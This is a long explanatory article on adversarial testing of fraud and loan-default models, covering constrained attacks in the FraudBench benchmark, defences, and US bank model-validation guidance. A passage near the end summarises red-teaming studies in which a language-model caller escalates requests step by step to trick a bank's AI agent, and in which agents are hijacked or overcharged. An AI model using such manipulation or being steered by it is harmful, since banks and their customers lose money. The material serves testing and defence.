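Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets. IEEE-CIS is the competition data on which Kireev and colleagues tested their greedy search, and 3.5% of its payments are fraudulent. CCFD contains the anonymized European card payments also used in the FRAUD-RLA tests, with 0.17% fraud. Sparkov contains simulated card payments, with 0.6% fraud. LCLD contains loans from the US company Lending Club, and the models predict default rather than fraud; 20% of the borrowers defaulted. The models were a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network.

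The main attack was CAPGD, a white-box attack on neural networks introduced in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). It repeatedly changes a record in the direction that most increases the model's error, and pulls the record back whenever it moves too far from its starting values. As published, CAPGD also accounts for the rules that real records obey, by converting each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts, so the penalty could be the number of excess accounts. After each step, the attack also recalculates any value that the other values determine.

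An attack that follows the rules can still fail if it searches badly. An earlier constrained attack, which shortened its steps on a fixed schedule, left one loan model's accuracy unchanged at 68.3%. CAPGD, which halves its steps only when progress stalls, cut the same model's accuracy to 0.2%. A tester who had used only the earlier attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

In FraudBench, the attack took ten steps and could change each number by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. In the Lending Club data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, that would be about 836 dollars of loan amount or 6,164 dollars of annual income. Zeng and colleagues then applied four sets of rules:

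1. **No constraints.** Every altered record counts, including impossible ones.
2. **Filtering afterwards.** The attack runs in the same way, and the tester then throws out the impossible records.
3. **Built-in constraints.** The program repairs the record after every step of the attack, so that the next step starts from a more realistic record.
4. **Built-in constraints and frozen features.** The attack also can't touch features outside the attacker's control, such as credit-bureau records.

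### How the repair works

On the loan data, the main repair uses the formula for a fixed monthly instalment:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

Here r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If one step of the attack lowers the amount to 9,500 dollars and the instalment to 320, the record becomes impossible, because a 9,500-dollar loan on these terms has an instalment of 315.54. The repair keeps the new amount and changes the instalment to 315.54. This is called projection, because it moves the record back into the set of possible ones.

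Categories need a different repair. A model usually stores the card brand as several columns, with a 1 in the column for the card's brand and a 0 in the others. After an attack step, a Visa payment might have 0.93 in the Visa column and 0.07 in the Mastercard column. The repair sets the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0, so the card is a Visa again.

This has a side effect that Zeng and colleagues don't discuss. If the columns hold plain zeros and ones and none can move by more than 0.1, the Visa column never falls below 0.9 and the Mastercard column never rises above 0.1. The repair then always restores the original brand, so the attack can never switch a category. In the tests by Kireev and colleagues, the attacker evaded the model entirely by switching categories, such as the email domain and the type of card. FraudBench's constrained tests seem to leave out those evasions.

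### The results

Zeng and colleagues count a feasible success when the attack changes the model's decision and the altered record obeys every rule. The counts are averages over three runs, which explains the fractions. These are the results for the undefended neural network:

| Rules | Loans: PR-AUC | Loans: feasible successes | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: feasible successes | Sparkov: PR-AUC | Sparkov: feasible successes |
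|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| No constraints | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Filtering afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 | 0 |
| Built-in constraints | 0.105 | 2,071 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17 |
| Built-in constraints and frozen features | 0.105 | 2,832 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13 |

On the loan data, with the same budget, an attack that followed the rules from the start succeeded more than 700 times as often as one that ignored them and was filtered afterward. The 3.7 successes left after filtering make the model look almost invulnerable, but they only reflect how rarely an attack that ignores the rules happens to obey them. The filtered PR-AUC is also misleading. On IEEE-CIS, none of the altered records was feasible, yet the score was 0.433, the same as with no attack, so the test seems to have replaced the rejected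 records with the originals.

Freezing features raised the number of successes on the loan data, even though it gives the attacker less freedom. It barely changed how often the attack fooled the model, but more of the changed decisions were feasible. With built-in constraints alone, 73.2% were feasible, which implies about 2,830 changed decisions in all. With frozen features, all 2,832 were feasible. Freezing probably stopped the attack from breaking rules that the instalment repair doesn't cover, such as the limit on open accounts.

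On IEEE-CIS, freezing features did protect the model. The same calculation gives about 198 changed decisions with built-in constraints, but only 4.3 when the attack had to leave some features unchanged. The model evidently relied on features that the tester had barred the attacker from changing. On Sparkov, most of the damage disappeared once the repair ruled out mixed categories, so the unconstrained PR-AUC of 0.005 mostly reflects payments that could never exist.

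CCFD served as a control. Its disguised features have no meaning from which to derive rules, so filtering changed nothing.

A test can give an impossible record partial weight instead of counting it fully or discarding it. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that gives altered records less weight the further they are from the original, beyond a set allowance. A record that exceeds the allowance by half gets a weight of 0.55, and one at twice the allowance gets 0.1. AURORA penalizes invalid categories only in records already beyond the allowance, so an impossible record close to the original can still count in full. It also offers versions of its attacks that repair categories in the same way as FraudBench. The researchers tested AURORA on a model that detects network intrusions, not fraud.

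### From loans to fraud

FraudBench's headline figure, the rise from 3.7 to 2,832, comes from loan default. A card thief controls far fewer of the model's inputs than a loan applicant does, so the figure doesn't show that fraud detectors are hundreds of times weaker than filtered tests suggest.

The loan model was also weak before the attack. Its PR-AUC was 0.308, while random ranking would give about 0.20, the share of borrowers who defaulted. Under attack its PR-AUC fell to 0.105, about the lowest possible at that default rate, which means it ranked almost every borrower who defaulted as safer than every borrower who repaid.

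FraudBench counts any changed decision as a success, so its total can include good loans that the attack made look bad, which no applicant would want. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues attacked only records that the model had already caught and that belonged to the class an attacker would want to disguise, which is closer to what a bank needs to test.

Other choices about the attacker change the loan result too. Niewzwaag and colleagues also attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club loans, but their slope-following attacks pushed only towards approval and could alter only four fields, including income and credit-card balances but not the loan amount. The attacks weakened the model but came nowhere near completely reversing the ranking. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.901 to 0.872, and the share of defaults that the model caught fell from 77% to 70%.

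The IEEE-CIS result is more relevant to payments and more reassuring. PR-AUC fell only from 0.433 to 0.412 when the attack had to follow the rules and stay within the attacker's limits. This fits the FRAUD-RLA result, in which a random forest resisted an attacker who couldn't see or control the customer's history. A bank could make the same comparison with one group of features frozen at a time, repeating the attack to find out which features its model's robustness depends on.

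The reassurance depends on whether the tester froze the right features. Zeng and colleagues call their choice for IEEE-CIS conservative, meaning that it lets the attacker change little. Freezing an aggregated feature, such as the amount spent in the last seven days, assumes that the fraudster can't affect it. But a fraudster can raise that total by making several small payments, or lower it by waiting until an old burst of spending drops out. A fairer test would let such a feature change, but only in ways that a sequence of payments could produce.

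### Which model looks best

CAPGD follows the slope of the model's loss, so it doesn't work on decision trees. To compare all three models, Zeng and colleagues used *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a black-box attack that uses the model's scores. It makes random changes and keeps only those that move the score in the attacker's favor. The changes start large and get smaller as the search continues.

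| Data | No constraints (best to worst) | Filtering afterwards (best to worst) |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network 0.109, ensemble 0.063, XGBoost 0.037 | XGBoost 0.548, ensemble 0.516, neural network 0.432 |
| Loans | XGBoost 0.179, ensemble 0.139, neural network 0.121 | Ensemble 0.367, XGBoost 0.360, neural network 0.305 |

On IEEE-CIS, the ranking reversed completely. Changing the measure also changed the winner under the same unconstrained attack, because the attack flipped 192 of the neural network's decisions but only 109 of XGBoost's.

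The reversal is less informative than it looks, because after filtering, the neural network's PR-AUC was almost the same as with no attack (0.432 against 0.433 on IEEE-CIS, and 0.305 against 0.308 on loans). So the filtered ranking is probably close to an ordinary ranking on recorded data, and the unconstrained ranking is based largely on impossible payments. A bank choosing a model would want a ranking from attacks with built-in constraints, but Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack that way. XGBoost and similar tree models are common in fraud detection, so this is the benchmark's most important gap.

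Square Attack may also be a weak test for payments. Its designers based it on the way image models process neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring columns in a payment record have no such relation. On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. The comparison is rough because the attacks limit their changes differently, but the model would have looked much safer if tested only with Square Attack.

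### How the defences fared

Zeng and colleagues compared the defences under the strictest rules, with built-in constraints and frozen features, except on CCFD, which has no rules to apply:

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 |

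Adversarial training helped on the three datasets with constraints. On the loan data, the trained model scored higher under attack (0.316) than the undefended model scored without an attack (0.308). Results from Niewzwaag and colleagues suggest why such gains should be interpreted with care. One of their models, trained against an attack of a fixed size, had an ROC area of 0.980 on attacked applications but only 0.901 on unaltered ones. They explain that the attack shifts defaulting borrowers' records by a regular amount, which the model learns to recognise. An attacker who made changes of a different size might not leave that trace. Training against an attack that makes only the smallest change needed produced smaller gains, which they believe genuinely strengthened the decision boundary.

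The clipping defence replaced any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. It was unlikely to stop this attack, which moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so only values that were already extreme would reach the limit. Clipping made things worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, probably because unusual amounts are evidence of fraud and clipping hides some of that evidence. Rejecting absurd inputs still catches clumsy attackers and data errors, but a bank shouldn't count it as protection against evasion.

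The ensemble did best on CCFD, at 0.794, but it scored 0.030 on IEEE-CIS and 0.093 on Sparkov, far below the undefended neural network. Averaging several models is therefore not a reliable defence either.

### Small samples and no calendar

To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues kept a random 10% of each dataset and used a fifth of that for testing. For CCFD, this leaves about 5,700 payments, only ten of them frauds. With so few frauds, the model's PR-AUC without an attack had a standard deviation of 0.189 across the three runs, which is larger than the 0.085 drop under attack. The CCFD results therefore support few conclusions, and they don't show whether the ensemble is better on that dataset. The IEEE-CIS results are more reliable because the test set has about 410 frauds, but they also come from only three runs.

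The split also ignored time, so a model could learn from payments made after the ones it was tested on, which never happens in live use. Out-of-time testing would probably lower the models' scores even without an attack, and could change their ranking. It would also allow a more realistic attack, in which the bank updates the model after the fraudster has probed it.

The budget is also not tied to money, a flaw that Kireev and colleagues criticised in the usual definition of an attack. Zeng and colleagues call their test a first stress test and say that future work should use profits and costs. A price list like the one from Kireev and colleagues could supply the costs, but it prices each changed feature separately, and some of the built-in constraints link features. For example, a smaller loan automatically changes the instalment, and the borrower should not be charged for both changes.

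### When the customer is an AI agent

FraudBench assumes that each payment is made by a person or by a fraudster posing as that person. Payments by AI agents can go wrong even when everyone is who they claim to be. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes agents that buy online services for tiny sums without asking a person to confirm each purchase. A seller with the correct web address and payment details can deliver the service but charge 30% more than the listed price, and identity checks would not detect the overcharge.

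The benchmark contains 20 classes of fraud, including overcharging, adding invented fees, splitting payments to stay under a limit, and replacing the payee. The researchers generated its traffic from statistics on real agent payments. They set their detector's thresholds using only honest traffic, aiming to flag no more than 10% of honest sessions, and it flagged 6.5%. On eight of the 20 classes, the detector flagged fraudulent sessions no more often than honest ones, which is no better than flagging sessions at random.

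Overcharging is one of the classes that are hard to detect, because honest prices also move. In the simulated traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, while dishonest sellers charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote. The detector tolerated prices up to 1.45 times the quote and caught 3% of the overcharging. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases. Another of the eight classes, in which the seller takes the full price and delivers a cheaper version, was a control that no available evidence could reveal.

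The count of eight isn't exact, because each class has only about 30 test sessions and a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The detector caught 11% of a ninth class, in which an agent pays unusually often, which is also statistically indistinguishable from chance. It caught every false identity and every case of retry farming, in which a seller profits when an agent pays again for the same thing, but simple checks are enough to catch these. Srivastava and Paul designed both the frauds and the detector, which could have made the detector look better than it is, though its many poor results make this less of a worry.

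Even a better detector might not pay for itself. The median payment was 0.7 cents, so a one-dollar human review would cost 143 times as much. Reviewing agents after they have accumulated suspicious behavior would make more sense than reviewing payments.

The simulated fraudsters don't react to the detector. The researchers fixed each class of fraud in advance, and they withheld a separate test they had built with an adapting attacker. Failures against fixed fraud are informative, because a seller who overcharges without trying to hide it already gets away with it 97% of the time. Successes are less informative, because a fraudster could adapt. The detector caught 89% of agents' sessions in which payments rose step by step, but someone who learned which increases raised an alarm could raise payments more slowly. Srivastava and Paul released the detector and a set of its thresholds, so an attacker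 facing that exact version wouldn't need to probe it. A test with an adapting attacker, such as FRAUD-RLA, also measures how quickly a detector becomes less effective.

Other tests of AI agents that handle money have similar limits. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) simulated several attacks and caught 72% of those in which a criminal had taken control of an agent, but offers no evidence from live payments. A second paper called *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) comes closer to simulating an attacker who adapts. It used a language model to play a caller who tries to trick a bank's AI agent. The caller may fail, change approach and then make a request that would look harmless on its own. Four models playing the bank's agent handled between 49% and 65% of the attacks safely. The best model safely handled nine of the 17 longest chains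 of this kind. Pai and Xian avoided heavily safety-trained models for the caller because these often refused to play a fraudster, which would have made the bank's agent look safer than it was.

The caller adapts only within a conversation, though, and carries nothing it learns into the next one. Each scenario has a written plan, and the main results come from a single attempt per scenario.

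## What United States validation guidance asks for, and why attackers are missing from it

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation set the guidance that American banks follow when they validate models, and they replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, supersedes both a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering and SR 11-7, which had shaped model validation since 2011. Its twelve pages mention out-of-sample testing, which uses records the developers kept out of the training data, and out-of-time testing. They don't mention attackers, or anyone else who might behave differently because of the model.

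### Which fraud detectors the guidance covers

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, puts the earlier cut-off at 1 billion. Banks below 30 billion come into scope mainly if they rely on many models or complex ones. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that their umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

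The federal agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Fixed rules with no such theory behind them don't count, so the guidance covers only part of a fraud detector. If a bank added a rule to the toy model that declined every payment above 500 euros to a new payee, the rule would fall outside the guidance, although it would move the decision boundary. Because the model and the rules work together, a validator who examines the model alone is studying a different boundary from the one fraudsters face. The agencies do ask banks to consider how their models affect one another, but a rule that accepts a payment despite a high score isn't a model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers, too, often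 attack a model in isolation when in practice it is one part of a larger system.

Generative and agentic AI are also out of scope, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named for the term a recent executive order adopted for AI, gave examiners a separate framework for these systems. The framework covers fraud detection, but a footnote leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as an XGBoost fraud model, under the April guidance, SR 26-2. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

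SR 26-2 isn't enforceable either. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. But the law firm Davis Polk notes that examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was effectively a rule. The piece predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test their AI systems. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue supervisory criticism.

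### The three parts of validation, applied to a fraud model

Validators first assess conceptual soundness, which means whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. For the toy model, they would ask why the developers chose a weighted sum, why night counts for 0.8, and whether the system identifies a new payee before the payment goes through or only afterwards. Where theory helps little, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. That comparison can miss a great deal, as it would have with the two models that both had perfect test scores before FRAUD-RLA attacked them.

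This part of the review could still cover attackers. Training a fraud model on old records assumes that fraudsters will behave as they did before, and validators are supposed to examine assumptions. They could list the inputs that a fraudster can set freely and measure how much recall drops when those inputs are blanked out, as Kireev and colleagues did. The April text allows such a test, since it describes testing as a range of possible activities, but it doesn't prompt anyone to run one.

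Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. For a fraud model, this mostly means measuring precision, recall or PR-AUC on payments made after the training data ends. A blocked payment has no outcome, so unless the customer confirms that it was genuine, the bank has to guess whether the model was right.

The third part is ongoing monitoring, in which the bank checks that the model still works as products, exposures, activities, clients, data and markets change. The agencies' list doesn't include changes in criminals' tactics, though a bank could reasonably treat these as a change in the relevance of its data. Monitoring will eventually detect a successful attack, but it may take a while. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and blocks 800 of those. If a gang then gets 300 additional fraudulent payments past the model each day,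 recall falls from 80% to 62%. But the gang's payments are only 0.03% of the traffic, so the overall pattern of scores hardly changes, and the bank sees the fall in recall only as customers report their losses.

How much of this work a bank does depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. For models that a bank considers immaterial, the agencies accept that it may do little more than keep a list and watch performance. A fraud model's exposure is better measured by the losses it prevents, which are also what an attacker could take, than by current fraud losses. Current losses fall as the model improves, so using them would make a better model look less important.

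### How close the 2011 guidance came

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was much more specific about testing. Developers were to try extreme input values and test the model in scenarios outside the range of ordinary expectations. Validators were to check that small changes to the inputs moved the output by a reasonable amount, and to change several inputs together to find unexpected interactions. None of these instructions appears in SR 26-2. SR 11-7's chapters on development and validation don't mention attackers either, and the tests they describe are not attacks, although they resemble them.

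The toy model passes all of these tests. Lowering the 600-euro night payment by 10 euros moves its score from 0.668 to 0.659, a small change in the right direction. A payment of a million euros scores almost exactly 1, and one of zero euros to a familiar payee by day scores 0.02. No combination of inputs gives an unexpected score, since the model only adds their separate effects. A validator would call the model stable, but a fraudster can still get 600 euros through by waiting until morning.

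The tests look for outputs that change too much, but a fraudster needs only enough change to get an approval, at a cost that keeps the fraud worthwhile. A bank that still varies several inputs at once has most of what it needs for an adversarial test. It would only have to add limits on which inputs a fraudster can change, a cost for each change, and a search for the cheapest change that turns a decline into an approval.

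SR 11-7 also asked banks to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's answer aside. If overrides kept improving on the model, the bank was to consider rebuilding it. For a fraud model, such a pattern could be a good early sign of evasion, because investigators who keep stopping payments that the model approved have noticed something the model misses. Orrick lists override analysis among the details that the new guidance leaves out, along with early-warning metrics and side-by-side tests of old and adjusted models, though banks can still use all of these.

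### Why there is no attacker

Attackers are probably missing partly because the regulators had other uses of models in mind. The 2011 guidance lists many uses, including underwriting credit, valuing assets and setting capital, but not fraud detection. Its example of back-testing is value at risk, an estimate of how much a trading portfolio could lose. Market prices aren't set by people studying one bank's estimate in order to beat it. The 2026 text is shorter and more general, and it keeps the same three-part structure.

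That explains the gap in 2011 better than the gap in 2026, because by then researchers had spent more than a decade attacking classifiers. The gap remained for several practical reasons, some stronger than others.

Validators work mainly from records, which can't show how criminals would respond to a new model. But banks already estimate their losses in hypothetical recessions, and testing models against hypothetical attackers would be no stranger. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) combines the two ideas by measuring how well financial models withstand attacks under different economic conditions.

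Fraud labels are least reliable where evasion succeeds, because customers don't report every fraud the model misses. Suppose a model blocks 80 of 100 frauds in a month, and customers report 15 of the 20 it missed. Measured recall is 80 out of 95, or 84%, close to the true 80%. The fraudsters then switch to smaller payments. The model now blocks only 40 of 100 frauds, and customers overlook most of the rest, reporting 10 of the 60. Measured recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, so the validator sees a fall of four points when true recall has halved to 40%. The 50 unreported frauds also go into the next training set as genuine payments, so the next model learns to approve more like them.

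Late reports add to the problem. Chandrakant Maheshwari, the lead model validator at Flagstar Bank, says in ProSight's interview *Fraud Model Validation* that fraud plays out over minutes to days and that the loss has happened by the time anyone confirms a pattern. But he also says that fraud models are easier to check than models that detect money laundering. A bank can compare a fraud model's predictions with confirmed losses, whereas a suspicious activity report never confirms that anyone laundered money.

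Bad labels are more a reason for adversarial testing than against it. The tester alters confirmed frauds, so every altered payment has a known label without a customer having to notice it. The method can't reveal kinds of fraud that the bank has never confirmed.

A validator has to record what the model was tested against and whether it passed, but researchers have not agreed on a standard attacker to test against. FraudBench found between four and nearly 3,000 successful evasions of one loan model, depending on the rules of the test. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that protection against one attack carries over only partly to others. Results also depend on the size of the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), a credit model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.735 with no attack. It fell to about 0.71 when the attacker could move each input by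 a hundredth of its normal spread, to 0.66 at a twentieth, and to about 0.56 at a tenth. With a pass mark of 0.65, the model would pass if the tester chose a twentieth and fail if the tester chose a tenth.

This is the most serious practical reason, but it applies to other tests too. The agencies set no pass mark for recall or calibration. SR 26-2 refers to performance thresholds that the bank itself has established, and SR 11-7 told banks to use several tests because each has weaknesses. A bank could likewise describe two or three attackers based on its own cases, such as a thief with ten cards who sees only approvals and declines, and report the result for each.

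Defending models against attack involves both model development and security, and neither profession fully covers it. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, and five had working knowledge of it. One security analyst, whose daily worries were phishing and malware, called attacks on models "futuristic". Many security analysts assumed that the big machine-learning libraries were already protected, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to handle the problem. Asked which attack would do the most harm, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, the kind of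 altered inputs used in evasion.

The interviews are six years old and only two of the organisations were banks. Newer evidence is consistent with them but limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. Twelve people are too few to show that the two groups differ. On one of the study's two measures of background, the p-value (the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed) was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, which are practically the same although they fall on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05. On the other measure, the values were 0.017 and 0.101. Kakkad and colleagues also cite interviews in which practitioners had little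 exposure to such attacks, and others in which they prioritised making the product work.

A larger survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that security incidents involving models were less common than ordinary security incidents. The threat may be small, or few people may recognize such an incident. For example, a successful evasion of a payment model looks like an ordinary fraud loss.

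None of these surveys asked bank validators, so the closest available evidence about them is an interview with Maheshwari. Maheshwari warns that criminals adapt and may be systematically exploiting a threshold that a bank set a year ago. The recommended validation steps start with the bank's own assessment of its fraud risks, then cover the soundness of the design, data quality, whether the training frauds are out of date, thresholds, performance for different groups of customers, fairness and documentation. They don't include simulating an attacker. One interview can't establish what the profession does, and it may not cover every step that Flagstar takes. But it suggests that ignorance of adaptive criminals isn't the obstacle to adversarial testing, since an experienced validator can take the threat seriously and still check for outdated data rather than simulate attacks.

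The organisational obstacle is probably the easiest to remove. SR 26-2 asks for "objective experts" with suitable knowledge and enough standing to get things changed, and doesn't say which department they should come from. A bank's fraud investigators know what thieves do after a transaction is declined, and its security staff are used to attacking their own systems.

Many banks buy their fraud models from vendors. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may keep its code, data and method secret, but they still expect the bank to understand how the product works and to monitor it. The bank can't run white-box tests without those details, but black-box attacks need only the scores or decisions it receives as a customer. A long series of artificial queries looks like model extraction, so a vendor could reasonably refuse to allow it. The vendor could instead run the test itself and give its clients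 the results. Maheshwari recommends that banks put their own model on top of the vendor's and validate how the two interact. The bank would have to test that combination itself, because the vendor can't see it.

### The case against requiring it

The attacks that researchers study have little to do with what criminals do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from three case studies that real attackers use simple tactics, which is why security staff haven't prioritised defences against research attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, finding that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need neither knowledge of the model nor any queries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*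 (2023) reviews published examples of supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public list. Some wouldn't have achieved what a real criminal wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. For each case, the paper looks for a design change in the surrounding system that would have reduced the risk at lower cost than a more robust model.

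On this view, a bank that spends a month computing white-box attacks on its fraud model is preparing for attacks that researchers use but fraudsters rarely do. It would stop more theft by spending that month linking devices to accounts or asking customers to confirm unusual payments.

This argument largely holds against white-box testing, but not against adversarial testing in general, because a test can use simple tactics too. Moving a payment to midday, cutting the amount after a decline and waiting a week before using a new token need no mathematics, and there is at least indirect evidence that fraudsters do the last two. An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes the obvious way to do this, which is to try random changes and keep the best. FRAUD-RLA doesn't need the detector's gradients either. Apruzzese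 and colleagues don't conclude that testing is useless. They ask researchers to define attackers precisely and by what an attack costs, and a bank would need the same definition.

A second objection is that live fraud already tests the model for free, since thousands of criminals attack it every day with tactics that no simulation could invent. On this view, responding quickly to attacks matters more than anticipating them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are least practical against models that keep changing, because what the attacker learned soon goes out of date. A fraud model that the bank retrains every night would be hard to evade by slow, careful probing.

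Suppose, using invented figures, that an adversarial test costs 20,000 euros in staff time and that an undiscovered weakness lets through 50 extra frauds of 400 euros a day, or 20,000 euros a day. If the bank would take 14 days to notice and repair the weakness, it would lose 280,000 euros, so the test pays for itself if it has more than a one-in-14 chance of finding the weakness first. If the bank would take two days, the chance must exceed one in two. Testing beforehand can therefore be a poor investment for a bank that retrains quickly. But retraining has to wait for fraud labels, and successful evasions are labelled last or never. Each retraining also produces a new boundary, which no criminal has yet tested and which may be weaker than the old one.

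The third objection is that another compulsory test could delay urgent updates. Under SR 11-7, banks were to validate material changes to a model and review every model at least once a year. Orrick reports that the old guidance led to heavy spending on validation cycles and documents, and that, according to industry feedback and the OCC's comments, examiners and banks applied it more rigidly than the regulators intended. The 2021 statement had clarified that banks could update their anti-money-laundering models quickly, but the agencies withdrew it without a replacement. If the added test held up an urgent update for ten days, the bank in the example would lose 200,000 euros in that time.

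SR 26-2 partly addresses this worry. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, provided that it tells the people affected and adds controls, such as closer monitoring or limits on use. A new wave of fraud is an obvious example. The bank could release the update, run the attack the same evening and tighten a rule if the result is bad. Running the attack rarely takes too long. At five seconds per record, the greedy search of Kireev and colleagues would process 1,000 frauds in about an hour and a half. Kumar and colleagues hoped to see such attacks added to the automatic checks that software goes through before release. That would suit frequent retraining better than an annual review.

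The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a compulsory test would encourage banks to run a weak one. A bank under pressure to pass could pick an attack that produces impossible records, throw those records out and report that almost nothing got through. FraudBench's loan model would have passed such a test. The board would then have written assurance that the model withstands attack, which is worse than having none. Regulators couldn't prevent this by naming a particular test method, because it would soon be out of date and vendors would train their models to pass it.

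The evidence supports a modest expectation better than a fixed requirement. Examiners could ask a large bank what attacker its fraud model is meant to withstand, how the bank knows the model can do so, and how quickly it would notice if it were wrong. A bank that relies on fast retraining could cite its repair times, but one that retrains twice a year would need stronger evidence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a request for information on model risk, and on banks' use of AI in particular, which will give the agencies a chance to ask these questions.

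### An attack in a validator's terms

A success rate against a simulated attacker means little to a risk committee, which is used to expected loss and calibration. Expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money the bank would not recover, times the amount owed. A fraud model is calibrated if its scores match actual fraud rates, so that about 30% of payments with a score of 0.3 turn out to be fraudulent. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean score and the true rate across groups of cases with similar scores, weighted by group size.

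In Baviskar's study, the attacker had full knowledge of a small neural network trained for the study and could change each input by up to 0.05 on a scale where the normal spread is 1. The study is presented as covering credit and fraud, but its method section demonstrates the approach on loan defaults and only discusses how to extend it to fraud.

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.735 | 0.658 |
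| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss (notional units) | 15,071 | 15,841 |
| Loss exceeded in the worst 5% of cases | 37,376 | 38,141 |

Expected loss rose by 5%, and the calibration error nearly doubled. Baviskar concludes that adversarial training recovered much of the damage. That seems right for calibration, where the error under attack fell to about 0.03, but not for ranking. The trained model scored 0.743 without an attack and 0.666 with one, a drop of 0.077, exactly the same as the original model's. Training made the model slightly better in general but no harder to attack by that measure. Baviskar also suggests that changes in a model's SHAP explanations could serve as an early warning because they appear before the ROC area falls, but gives no figures for this.

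The 5% needs even more care because it is the model's own estimate of the loss. The attack pushed every record towards the wrong answer, making good borrowers look risky as well as bad ones look safe. There are usually more good borrowers, so the average estimated risk can rise without anyone losing more money. Real fraudsters would only make themselves look safer, and if nobody else changed anything, this measure of expected loss would go down. The paper is by a single independent researcher, and one entry in its reference list still has a placeholder for an identifying number, so its figures are best taken as an illustration of the format.

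The toy model shows how the same terms could work for payments. Take the 100 recorded frauds of 600 euros to new payees, 80 at night and 20 at midday, and add 62 genuine payments of the same kind:

| | Score | Genuine payments | Frauds on record | Frauds after the switch | Share fraudulent before | Share fraudulent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night (blocked) | 0.67 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 67% | 0% |
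| Midday (approved) | 0.475 | 22 | 20 | 100 | 48% | 82% |

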